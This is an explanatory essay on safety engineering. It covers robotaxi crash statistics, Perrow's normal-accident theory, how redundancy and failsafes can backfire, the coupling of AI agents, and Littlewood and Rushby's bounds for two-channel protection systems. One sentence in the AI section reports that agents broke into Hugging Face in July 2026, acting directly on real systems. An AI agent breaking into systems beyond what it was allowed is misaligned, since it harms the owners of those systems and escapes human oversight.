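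That is a good answer for aircraft, whose makers can justify their initial confidence. It is weaker for a car that depends on a learned model, and the people at risk include pedestrians who never agreed to take part. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept that companies will have to decide whether to deploy before they have enough data. They propose combining a practicable amount of testing with rigorous engineering, a strong safety culture and a commitment to learn from problems on the road.

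### What robotaxi fleets can now show

Some fleets are now large enough to measure harms that no test programme could. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to its figures, human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo's cars had about three, or 95% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury.

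A self-driving fleet can show a reduction in common harms much sooner than in rare ones. In Atlanta, 5.4 million miles were enough for Waymo to show a statistically significant reduction in injury crashes. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over that distance, so even if Waymo had had none, that would have been weak evidence that it reduces them.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the main result. It covered about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. After excluding minor incidents that a human driver wouldn't normally report to the police, the researchers found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The overall crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher than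 for humans in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. The researchers couldn't calculate rates for other robotaxi companies because those companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

Deaths are still too rare for a clear comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers, as Waymo acknowledges. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Zipper reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles, though the company wasn't directly responsible for either. Two crashes over that distance are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 18 million miles to one in 500 million, a range that includes the American average of about one death in 80 million miles.

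When Waymo provided 50,000 rides a week, Koopman calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need about 20 years without a death to match the average driver. The fleet has since grown so much that it has already driven most of the distance it would have covered in those 20 years, but it now needs many more miles because it has had fatal crashes. Koopman more recently estimated that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles.

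The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* relies on Waymos' much lower rate of serious injuries. That rate is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people on the streets where they operate. It is weaker evidence about deaths, because three serious crashes are too few to show what share of such crashes is fatal.

A fleet's average can also hide a danger to a small group. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about 93 crashes that injured pedestrians, and Waymo had seven. If one in a hundred pedestrians in such crashes uses a wheelchair, human drivers would have injured about one wheelchair user. A robotaxi fleet that had injured none could therefore still be as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers are, or more so. The data also provide little evidence about safety in snow, because the cities they cover get very little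 of it.

Miles driven by an old version of the software may also be weak evidence about a new one. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, whereas Waymo mostly combines all its versions because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. Zhao and colleagues calculated what a compromise would require. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor was 90% confident in it at the start. The new version then needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own if the assessor is 99% sure it is no worse than the old one, and 170 million if the assessor is only 80% sure. The same problem arises when a car moves to a new city. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 clean scenarios in the old setting raised confidence about the new one only from 84% to 90%, and more evidence from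 the old setting would have added little.

Waymo evaluates every new version before release, and its record on the road is some evidence that these evaluations work. But an update can put the same fault into every car at once, and the record covers far fewer updates than miles. After 20 updates without a serious fault, the upper limit on the share of bad updates is still about one in seven.

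## How can a failsafe cause an accident?

Testing can't show that a learned model fails rarely enough for dangerous work, so engineers add failsafes. But each failsafe is another part that can break, act at the wrong moment or disturb the parts around it. Failsafes caused accidents long before anyone used learned models, and the best-known attempt to explain them is Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents.

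### Perrow's theory

Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started as they should, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure in the reactor rose and opened a relief valve, itself a safety device, which then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

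Several small failures had combined in a way that the operators couldn't work out in time. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have such accidents if people run them for long enough. He called the accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

He placed systems on two axes. One concerns interactions. In a linear system, each step mainly affects the next, as on an assembly line, and a breakdown is easy to see. In a complex system, parts also affect each other in ways that nobody planned, and operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. The other axis is coupling. Two parts are tightly coupled if there is no slack between them, so that whatever happens to one immediately affects the other. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*,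 give an example for each combination:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Rail transport | Nuclear plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | Universities |

Perrow worried most about systems like nuclear plants, where complexity produces surprises and tight coupling leaves no time to understand them. A university is also complex, but if a professor falls ill, there is usually time to find a replacement.

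Perrow counted safety devices among the sources of complexity. A safety device needs its own sensors, power supply and rules, and it has to be connected to whatever it protects. A system of ten parts has 45 pairs of parts that might affect each other. If engineers add a safety device with its own sensor and power supply, there are 13 parts and 78 pairs. Most of these pairs will never interact, but someone has to work out which ones can. Perrow cited E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who had studied failures that disable several protections at once. Designers usually responded by adding more components, and Hagen concluded that the added complexity was causing the failures.

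### The Fermi reactor

The 1966 accident at Fermi 1, a reactor near Newport, Michigan, shows how this can happen. Its liquid sodium coolant entered at the bottom of the reactor vessel and flowed up through the fuel. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, explains that late in the design, someone pointed out that the fuel could melt, collect at the bottom and restart the nuclear chain reaction there. Engineers therefore installed sloping metal guides to spread out any molten fuel, and covered them with liners of zirconium, which has a high melting point.

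Two of the six liners came loose, and the sodium carried them upwards. In June 1966, the sodium leaving some fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) was 20 to 25% hotter than elsewhere, and by August it was 40 to 47% hotter. The staff thought the temperature sensors might be faulty, so they moved four assemblies to other positions to find out, and restarted the reactor on 4 October.

The next afternoon, at about 15% of full power, some temperatures were still too high. The operators also noticed that the control rods were further out than they should have been at this power level. The likely reason was that some of the fuel had already melted out of place. At 3:09 pm radiation alarms went off, and a failsafe successfully closed dampers in the ventilation ducts to keep radioactive material inside. The operators then shut the reactor down.

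Two assemblies had partly melted, one by nearly 40% and the other by about 25%. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) reports that later calculations and experiments indicated that a liner had blocked about 97% of the coolant flow through them. Workers did not see the loose zirconium liner until August 1967, when they lowered a periscope into the vessel, according to HyperPhysics' *Fermi I Breeder Reactor*. The liners were meant for a complete loss of coolant flow, which engineers concluded could not happen. They removed the remaining liners and added a device to detect malfunctions, which *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work* (Tashimo, 1970) describes.

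The liners created an interaction that the designers hadn't considered, as Perrow's theory would suggest. But Fermi is weak evidence that such accidents are unavoidable. The staff had almost four months of warnings, so they had plenty of time to respond, and Lochbaum points out that a reviewer could have prevented the accident by asking what would happen if a liner broke loose.

### Three ways that redundancy backfires

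Many failsafes rely on redundancy, or having more than one way to do the same job. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) gives three reasons, which also apply to machines and the people who run them.

One is common-cause failure, where a single cause disables several protections at once. Sagan's example is an aircraft's engines. A spare engine can keep the aircraft flying, but it can also explode and destroy the others. He assumed that 40% of engine failures are destructive in this way. Suppose, to keep the numbers readable, that each engine fails on one flight in ten. It then has a 4% chance of failing destructively and a 6% chance of simply stopping. If the aircraft can fly on any one engine,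 the chance of losing an aircraft with n engines is

1 − 0.96ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ

The chance of an accident is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two, 11.5% with three and 15.1% with four, so two engines are the safest choice. If only 1% of failures were destructive, the safest number would be three. Real engines are far more reliable, but the same trade-off exists, and Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for its 777.

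In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The two wing engines still provided enough thrust, so redundancy worked for the engines. But fragments from the explosion cut all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. The industry had considered it impossible to lose all three. Each system had its own pumps and fluid and was almost entirely independent of the others, but their pipes ran through the same part of the tail.

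Sagan's second reason is social shirking, when people take less care because they expect others to do the job. This can happen with two inspectors but not with two pumps, because the inspectors know about each other. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suggests that social shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which was apparently caused by switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Social shirking is Norman's guess. A large review can also miss a mistake because nobody was assigned to check that particular switch.

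The last is overcompensation, when people use a safety improvement as a reason to take more risk. Sagan applies it to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas leaked from a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and the cold had stiffened both. The night before the launch, engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had warned that cold weather might stop the first ring from sealing. In a passage that appears in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan recounts how all four senior managers at the company dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them about the second ring.

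Historians disagree about how much the backup mattered. The official inquiry emphasised pressure to launch on schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to accept signs of damage as normal. Sagan's account has the advantage of explaining why the managers changed their minds that night, but it doesn't rule out the other two.

Norman adds that conscientious workers will defeat a safeguard that gets in the way of their work. They prop open locked doors with wastebaskets and write down passwords that are too long to remember.

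### Do these effects outweigh the benefit?

Sagan showed that extra protection can backfire, but not how often it does. In his reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Bunn agreed that guards affect each other's performance and pointed out further problems, such as hurried background checks and overtired staff. But he argued that these effects don't show that more guards would be worse on balance.

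Adding guards can also improve security. A larger force may stand its ground where a smaller one, expecting to lose, might run away. It also has enough people to require that two are present for every critical task. And a single traitor, who could be disastrous in a force of five, probably wouldn't be in a force of 20.

Bunn also showed how much Sagan's result depended on his assumptions. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, two guards are 84% effective, four are 76% effective and six are 0% effective. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each extra guard. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100%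 and stays there well beyond 15 guards. No public data showed which assumption was right, so Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already run.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation where managers hire more guards whenever security seems too low. If nothing else happens, security rises to the desired level. The paper then added Sagan's three effects to the simulation, separately and together.

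Infiltration by terrorists was the common-cause effect. More guards meant more chances for an infiltrator to get in, especially once there were too many guards for managers to supervise. Security improved at first but began to fall before reaching its target, and managers responded by hiring even more guards. Shirking alone wasted effort without making security fall in the long run. Ghaffarzadegan's numbers in an earlier version of the paper imply that about 17 guards with plenty of backup do the work of ten without it. Combined with infiltration, shirking made the decline in security worse.

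Overcompensation, here opening more risky facilities when security seemed good, left the system with little margin, so infiltration could do more damage. It didn't cause a decline by itself, so Ghaffarzadegan counts two of Sagan's three hypotheses as supported. Security held up when managers expanded supervision along with the number of guards.

The simulation can show how the effects combine but not how strong they are, because Ghaffarzadegan had to assume their strengths. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. He also distinguished two kinds of common-cause failure, which helps engineers look for them. Either one part's failure causes another to fail, as when an engine explodes, or an outside cause affects several parts directly, as the cold affected Challenger's seals.

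### How failsafes do harm

A false trip is the simplest way for a failsafe to cause an accident. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had to cut its engines as soon as it touched the ground, or it might have tipped over. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect touchdown. In 1999 the legs unfolded during the descent and probably produced a brief signal that the software treated as a touchdown, so the software cut the engines while the lander was still in the air. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues stress in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that nothing had broken. The signal was normal for unfolding legs, and the software did what its specification required, so a second computer running the same software would have done the same.

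A failsafe can also act at the right time but put the system into a state that is dangerous in the circumstances. On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor can stop a landing, and this is almost always safe because there are few other aircraft nearby. At a busy airport, a pilot who sees danger on the runway can also abandon the landing and climb away, but Leveson and colleagues describe near misses between the climbing aircraft and another taking off from a crossing runway. They still want pilots to be able to abandon a landing, so they recommend changing the runways or traffic procedures to make it safe.

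Two protections can conflict and cause an accident that either alone would have prevented. In 2002, two aircraft were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. An automatic warning system told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who didn't know this, told the first crew to descend. They obeyed him, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) traces a collision of this kind to unclear rules about whether pilots must follow the automatic system or may override it.

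A fallback can also cause trouble when many units need it at once. Suppose a city has 200 driverless shuttle buses, and each one stops and asks a remote operator for help about once every ten hours. That makes 20 calls an hour. If each call takes three minutes, five operators can cope. Now suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights and all 200 buses call at once. The last bus will wait about two hours, and in the meantime the stopped buses may block ambulances. Waymo had a problem like this in San Francisco in December 2025. Testing a single bus would not reveal this problem, because the fallback works when only one bus needs it.

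A backup can hide a fault until it becomes serious. If a main pump fails and a spare takes over, the building still has water, so people may not notice that it no longer has a backup. The spare can also fail first, while idle. If it has a 1% chance of breaking each month and nobody tests it for five years, it has about a 45% chance of not working when somebody needs it. Software workarounds can hide faults too, as when Anthropic's workaround for a rounding problem concealed a more serious bug in Claude for months.

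Attackers can trigger some safeguards deliberately. Many companies lock an account after five wrong passwords to stop intruders from guessing. But anyone who knows the staff's usernames can lock everybody out by typing five wrong passwords for each. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco similarly immobilised Cruise and Waymo robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Engineers can't estimate this risk from how often safeguards trip by accident, because an attacker can trigger them as often as they like and choose the worst time.

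### When the update does the damage

Engineers have to keep updating safeguards against attackers, and each update can introduce a fault. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1% of the total, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Kroll and colleagues cite the outage as an example of how a surprising interaction can disrupt transport, financial markets and other essential services.

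The update was a file describing suspicious behaviour, not a new version of the program. The program looked for 21 values in a list that contained only 20, so it tried to read memory that it shouldn't have. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, which makes it harder for attackers to disable but also meant that its error crashed the whole computer. Many computers crashed again whenever they restarted, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

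CrowdStrike had a failsafe for bad updates, a program that checked each file before release. But the checker also wrongly assumed that there would be 21 values, so it didn't catch the mistake. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon, but not these files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, too late to prevent the damage. The company has since released such files in stages, which limits the damage from a bad update but makes some customers wait longer for protection.

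AI has made this trade-off harder by finding software flaws faster than people did, so organisations have to install more patches (repairs to software). A hurried patch can itself cause a breakdown, but if organisations wait, an attacker might use the flaw first.

### Are accidents really inevitable?

These examples show that failsafes can cause accidents, but Perrow also claimed that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. If he is right, such systems should have more accidents than others, but Leveson and colleagues argue that many don't. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous corner of his chart, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he considered less complex and less tightly coupled, has a long history of deadly accidents.

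Perrow's chart, which classifies industries by how complex and tightly coupled they are, has two limitations. It shows how likely an accident is but not what the accident would release, and a complicated bakery is still less dangerous than a simple explosives factory. It also classifies whole industries, although engineers can choose how tightly to couple a particular design. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. Perrow admitted that he might have judged an industry's complexity and coupling partly from how many accidents it had, which would make his argument circular.

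Leveson and colleagues' deeper objection is that Perrow confuses reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, whereas a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning its neighbours. Perrow defined accidents in terms of failures, so his theory has trouble explaining accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which every part did what it was supposed to.

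They agree with Perrow that redundancy is a poor defence against design mistakes and can make them worse, but say he is wrong to treat it as the main way to make a system safer. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary parts or loosen the coupling, and these changes may make the system simpler.

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, drew more optimistic conclusions from "high-reliability organisations", their term for organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. These organisations constantly look for small signs of trouble, let front-line staff make urgent decisions and use a lot of redundancy. On an aircraft carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the cables that stop a landing plane.

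Leveson and colleagues doubt that other organisations can simply copy them. The researchers picked organisations with good safety records, so their studies don't show that the practices they saw caused those records. The carriers were also operating in peacetime, when they could cancel flights in bad weather. Above all, the staff knew almost everything technical about their work, and their equipment changed slowly. Companies that use learned models have neither advantage, because nobody fully understands how the models work and developers replace them every few months. These companies can still adopt some of the habits, such as investigating near misses, but they have less reason to expect the same results.

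Perrow's theory is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in a design than for predicting how often it will fail. An engineer considering a new guard can ask what interactions it would create and how much time people would have to respond to them.

### Applying the theory to AI

AI systems can be complex in Perrow's sense because their operators can't see why a model gave a particular answer. Whether they are also tightly coupled depends on how the answer is used. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI systems were already tightly coupled, especially in financial trading, cyberspace and war, where they act too fast for a person to intervene. He was less worried about uses such as criminal sentencing, where people have time to examine a recommendation before acting on it.

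Maas applied Perrow's warning to failsafes. Monitoring software and automatic cut-offs add parts that can fail unnoticed or react in unexpected ways, which makes problems harder to locate. Failsafes can also make people too trusting. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries misidentified allied aircraft as enemies and shot them down. Operators had to authorise the launches, but they habitually trusted the system even when it was wrong.

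Five years later, Bianchi and colleagues instead considered AI systems complex but still loosely coupled, because few connected one model to another, although they noted that some language programs already did. They expected future systems to be both complex and tightly coupled, like nuclear plants, and imagined a self-driving car that a language model could steer and brake.

That judgment predates the widespread use of AI agents, which now run programs, send messages and give work to other agents, often without a person in between. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted directly on real computer systems, without someone reading their output first. For many agents, the coupling is now as tight as Bianchi and colleagues feared. Developers can still choose looser coupling, for instance by having an agent work on a copy of a company's files and letting someone inspect the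 changes before they take effect.

Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen that asks the user before the system acts. This loosens the coupling, but Patriot operators had a similar chance to stop a launch. A confirmation screen is more likely to help if it appears rarely and the user has enough time and information to judge the action. Maas also recommends limiting a system's speed outside its intended surroundings, and using varied AI designs so that one flaw doesn't affect them all.

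Developers often respond to a dangerous output by adding a filter. Kroll and colleagues compare current AI practice with past disasters and warn against relying on such additions. A filter may score well on a test of harmful answers, but that doesn't show that the whole system is safe. Safety also depends on who uses the system, what they do with its answers and who can stop a release. Kroll and colleagues mention a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous combination of drugs. If the hospital relies on a nurse to catch the mistake, the nurse may get the blame despite not having had the information needed to notice it.

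Kroll and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from other industries and don't compare AI systems with and without filters. So they give good reasons not to assume that a filter makes a system safe, but they don't show that filters usually make things worse. They accept that an extra control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model as the system changes. But they would rather redesign the system to remove the hazard, because this can reduce both risk and complexity.

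## When does a failsafe remove more risk than it adds?

Perrow's theory can help engineers find a guard's weak points, but to decide whether the guard is worth having, they have to compare the accidents it would prevent with the harm it would do. Littlewood and Rushby worked out how to make this comparison for a system with two channels, either of which can shut it down. Channel A is the main channel and is too complicated for anyone to claim that it has no faults. Channel B is a backup, simple enough that it might have none. At Sizewell B, A is the system with 100,000 lines of software and B is the hardwired one. On the shuttle bus, A could be the learned model and B a short program that brakes whenever a radar unit detects something close ahead.

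### Why engineers can't just multiply failure rates

Two channels that each fail on one demand in 1,000 will fail together on one in a million only if their failures are independent, so that a failure of one makes a failure of the other no more likely.

But some situations are hard for both. Suppose two programs watch for pedestrians, and each misses 1% of people on rainy nights and nobody at other times. If a tenth of all pedestrians appear on rainy nights, each program misses one person in 1,000 overall. On a rainy night, the chance that both miss the same person is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. Over all conditions, they both miss one person in 100,000, which is ten times as many as multiplication suggests. In general,

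P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here pA and pB are the overall failure rates, and θA and θB are the rates in each kind of situation. The last term, the covariance, measures how much the two channels tend to have high failure rates in the same situations. Engineers rarely know its value. It would be negative if one channel failed only at night and the other only by day, and the two would then fail together less often than multiplying pA by pB suggests.

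In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the versions vote, in the hope that they will fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 processed the same million inputs.

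Most of the programs, 23 in all, were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, only about 127 inputs would have caused two or more programs to fail, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can when a computer rounds its numbers. The shared mistakes appeared at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. Knight and Leveson said that a system with multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. They didn't conclude that multiple versions are useless, and they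 said that other programs might give different results.

AI agents now make it easy to write many versions. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be smaller. Programs written in different languages by different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same inputs.

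Ron and colleagues still found that voting helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, and groups of three that decided by majority failed on 131. Most of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, the others averaged about 173 failures. When two programs in a group made the same mistake, they outvoted the third, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

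### Why the chance of imperfection is different

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by having engineers estimate the probability that B is imperfect, rather than how often it fails. B is imperfect if it would fail dangerously on at least one demand. They then assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The system can therefore miss a trip only if A fails and B is imperfect.

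Engineers can multiply the probability that A fails on a demand by the probability that B is imperfect, because whether B is perfect doesn't change from one demand to the next. A rainy night makes A more likely to fail and may do the same to an imperfect B, but it can't make a perfect B imperfect. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system misses at most one demand in 100,000.

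In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) compare this to drawing a ball from each of two urns. One urn contains every demand the system might face, with a black ball for each demand on which A fails. The other contains every program that B's developers might have written, with a black ball for each unacceptable one. Knowing the colour of the first ball doesn't help you predict the colour of the second.

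Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also relax the requirement of perfection, because tests can't distinguish a perfect channel from one that fails extremely rarely. They only require B to be "quasi-perfect", meaning so reliable that it will probably never fail in service. For a reactor with two demands a year over 50 years, a channel that fails once in 10,000 demands has about a 99% chance of never failing. The bound then needs a small extra term for the failures that remain possible.

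Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for a simple channel that engineers have examined thoroughly, preferably with a formal proof. If the channel fails dangerously even once in the final tests, the claim no longer holds and engineers must replace the whole channel.

### Counting the false trips

B can also shut the system down when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby include this in an upper limit on the total risk per year:

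risk ≤ c1·d·(C + PA1·PB1) + cA2·FA2 + cB2·FB2·PB2

The first term covers missed trips:

- c1 is the cost of an accident, and d is the number of demands a year.
- C is the probability that a common cause defeats both channels.
- PA1 is the probability that A fails on a demand.
- PB1 is the probability that B is imperfect in a way that could make it miss a trip.

The second term covers A's false trips, where cA2 is the loss from each one and FA2 is the number a year. The last term covers B's false trips, where cB2 is the loss from each one, FB2 is the number B would cause in a year if it is imperfect in this way, and PB2 is the probability that it is. B has two probabilities of imperfection because it can be perfect in one respect and useless in the other, like a smoke alarm without a battery, which never gives a false alarm but can't warn of a fire.

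The last term exists only because engineers added B. A's false trips happen with or without B, so they don't affect the comparison.

Suppose that a system faces one demand a year and A fails on one demand in 1,000. An accident costs 1,000 times as much as one of B's false trips, which serves as the unit of cost. By itself, A carries a missed-trip risk of 1,000 × 1 × 0.001, or 1 unit a year. Suppose also that C is one in 100,000 and that an imperfect B would cause a false trip every two years. This illustration compares two possible guards, one that engineers have verified well enough to put both of its probabilities of imperfection at 1%, and one for which they can't claim any chance of perfection:

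| | Limit on missed-trip risk | Limit on false-trip risk from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A with a simple verified guard | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| A with a guard that has no claim to perfection | 1.01 | 0.5 | 1.51 |

The verified guard cuts the total by a factor of 40. The other guard appears to make things worse, but these figures are upper limits, and its limit assumes that it never catches anything A misses. (The extra 0.01 comes from adding common causes separately. B can't stop A from acting, so it doesn't really increase the number of missed trips.)

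A guard that isn't claimed to be perfect may still remove more risk than it adds, but engineers need data on how often it and A fail together to show this. In the example, the guard would have to catch more than half of the emergencies that A misses to make up for its false trips. Since A misses only one in 1,000, the engineers would need about 20,000 realistic test demands to see how the guard handles 20 misses.

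The result also depends on how often the danger arises. A guard can prevent an accident only when a demand occurs, but it can cause a false trip at any time. If the system faced one demand every 1,000 years, the verified guard would remove less than 0.001 units of risk a year and could still add 0.005.

The harm from each false trip matters too. If each one were a fifth as bad as an accident, the verified guard could add about as much risk as it removed. On American Airlines Flight 903, for example, a false trip blanked the instruments during a stall. A proof that the monitor met its specification wouldn't have prevented this, because the specification treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as bad data.

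### What the channels have in common

If A fails during testing, engineers may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements. B's developers worked from the same requirements, so the engineers have reason to doubt B too. The channels may also share a sensor. If the bus's learned model and its backup use the same camera, a dirty lens can degrade the input to both.

Littlewood and Rushby include all such doubts in C. They cautiously assume that any common cause makes the system fail on every demand. They suggest setting C at one in 100,000, which is also the lowest figure British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common-cause failures.

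This limits what engineers can claim, however good the channels are. Suppose they improve A's failure rate and B's probability of imperfection to one in 10,000 each. The product is then one in 100 million, but C is a thousand times larger, so improving either channel further hardly matters. In the worked example, C already accounts for half of the 0.02 that remains with the verified guard.

Littlewood and Rushby describe another way to account for these linked doubts without using C, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If engineers are 95% confident that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below one in 10,000, they can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million. But that leaves a 15% doubt, and even a small doubt about a design can account for nearly all of the estimated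 risk. It is more useful to give the channels separate sensors and have different people check the requirements than to find a more favourable calculation.

### Requiring one vote or two

Engineers can also decide how many channels must agree before the system shuts down. Suppose each channel misses 1% of real emergencies and reacts to 1% of harmless disturbances, and that these errors are independent:

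| Votes needed | Emergencies missed | Harmless disturbances that cause a trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 1% |
| One out of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two out of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two channels, engineers have to choose between reducing missed emergencies and reducing false trips. It makes sense to let either channel trigger a shutdown when a shutdown does little harm and a missed emergency would do a lot, and to require both when a false trip is the greater danger. A third channel lets engineers reduce both errors, but they have to build and maintain it, along with a device that counts the votes.

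Another option is to treat disagreement between programs as a warning. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg. If their results differed, the signals turned red. This works for trains because they can stop, but it doesn't help when both programs make the same mistake.

Errors with a common cause weaken all these arrangements. Suppose a tenth of each channel's errors affect every channel at once. Two-out-of-three voting then misses about 0.12% of emergencies instead of 0.03%, and a system in which either of two channels can act misses about 0.11% instead of 0.01%. Adding more channels of the same kind can't bring either figure below 0.1%.

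### The low-fuel warning that never came

On 8 February 2005, a Virgin Atlantic Airbus A340 was 11 hours into a flight from Hong Kong to London when one of its four engines stopped. A few minutes later, another began to lose power. *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (Air Accidents Investigation Branch, 2007) found that the tanks feeding these engines had run out, although about 27 tonnes of fuel remained elsewhere on board. The pilots opened valves that let the engines share fuel, which kept the second engine running, and they landed safely in Amsterdam.

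Two computers could move fuel into the engines' tanks, and the one that seemed healthier was in charge. It could no longer send its output, so its commands never reached the fuel system and its warnings never reached the pilots. It may still have rated itself healthier than the other computer, which would explain why it didn't hand over control. In *When Redundancy Actually Helps*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, lists four conditions for a backup to be useful, including that the system can reliably tell which of its parts are healthy. He is writing about data centres, but the condition applies here too.

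A separate device also measured the fuel and could have triggered a low-fuel warning. But the computer that displayed warnings ignored this device unless both fuel computers had failed, and it registered at least one as still working. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a plausible reason for this rule. The fuel computers had more sensor data and could measure the fuel level more accurately, so the designers may have wanted to avoid false alarms from the simpler device. But the rule made the backup depend on the system it was supposed to back up, and it suppressed a correct warning.

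This was probably a bad tradeoff, because a false alarm would only have led the pilots to check the fuel and follow a standard procedure. But frequent false alarms also add risk. According to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, faults in this aircraft's fuel computers had become so routine that crews effectively disregarded them after resetting the computers.

A better choice of what to monitor might have reduced both errors. Littlewood and Rushby recommend checking whether the fuel is in the right tanks, rather than waiting until one is nearly empty. Such a check seems unlikely to cause many false alarms, and the tank for the first engine fell below its normal range almost eight hours before the engine stopped. The investigators recommended letting the separate device trigger a warning at any time. The *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority records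 that the investigators also asked American regulators to check that low-fuel warnings on large aircraft are independent of the systems that control and measure the fuel.

### Can tests show that backups are independent?

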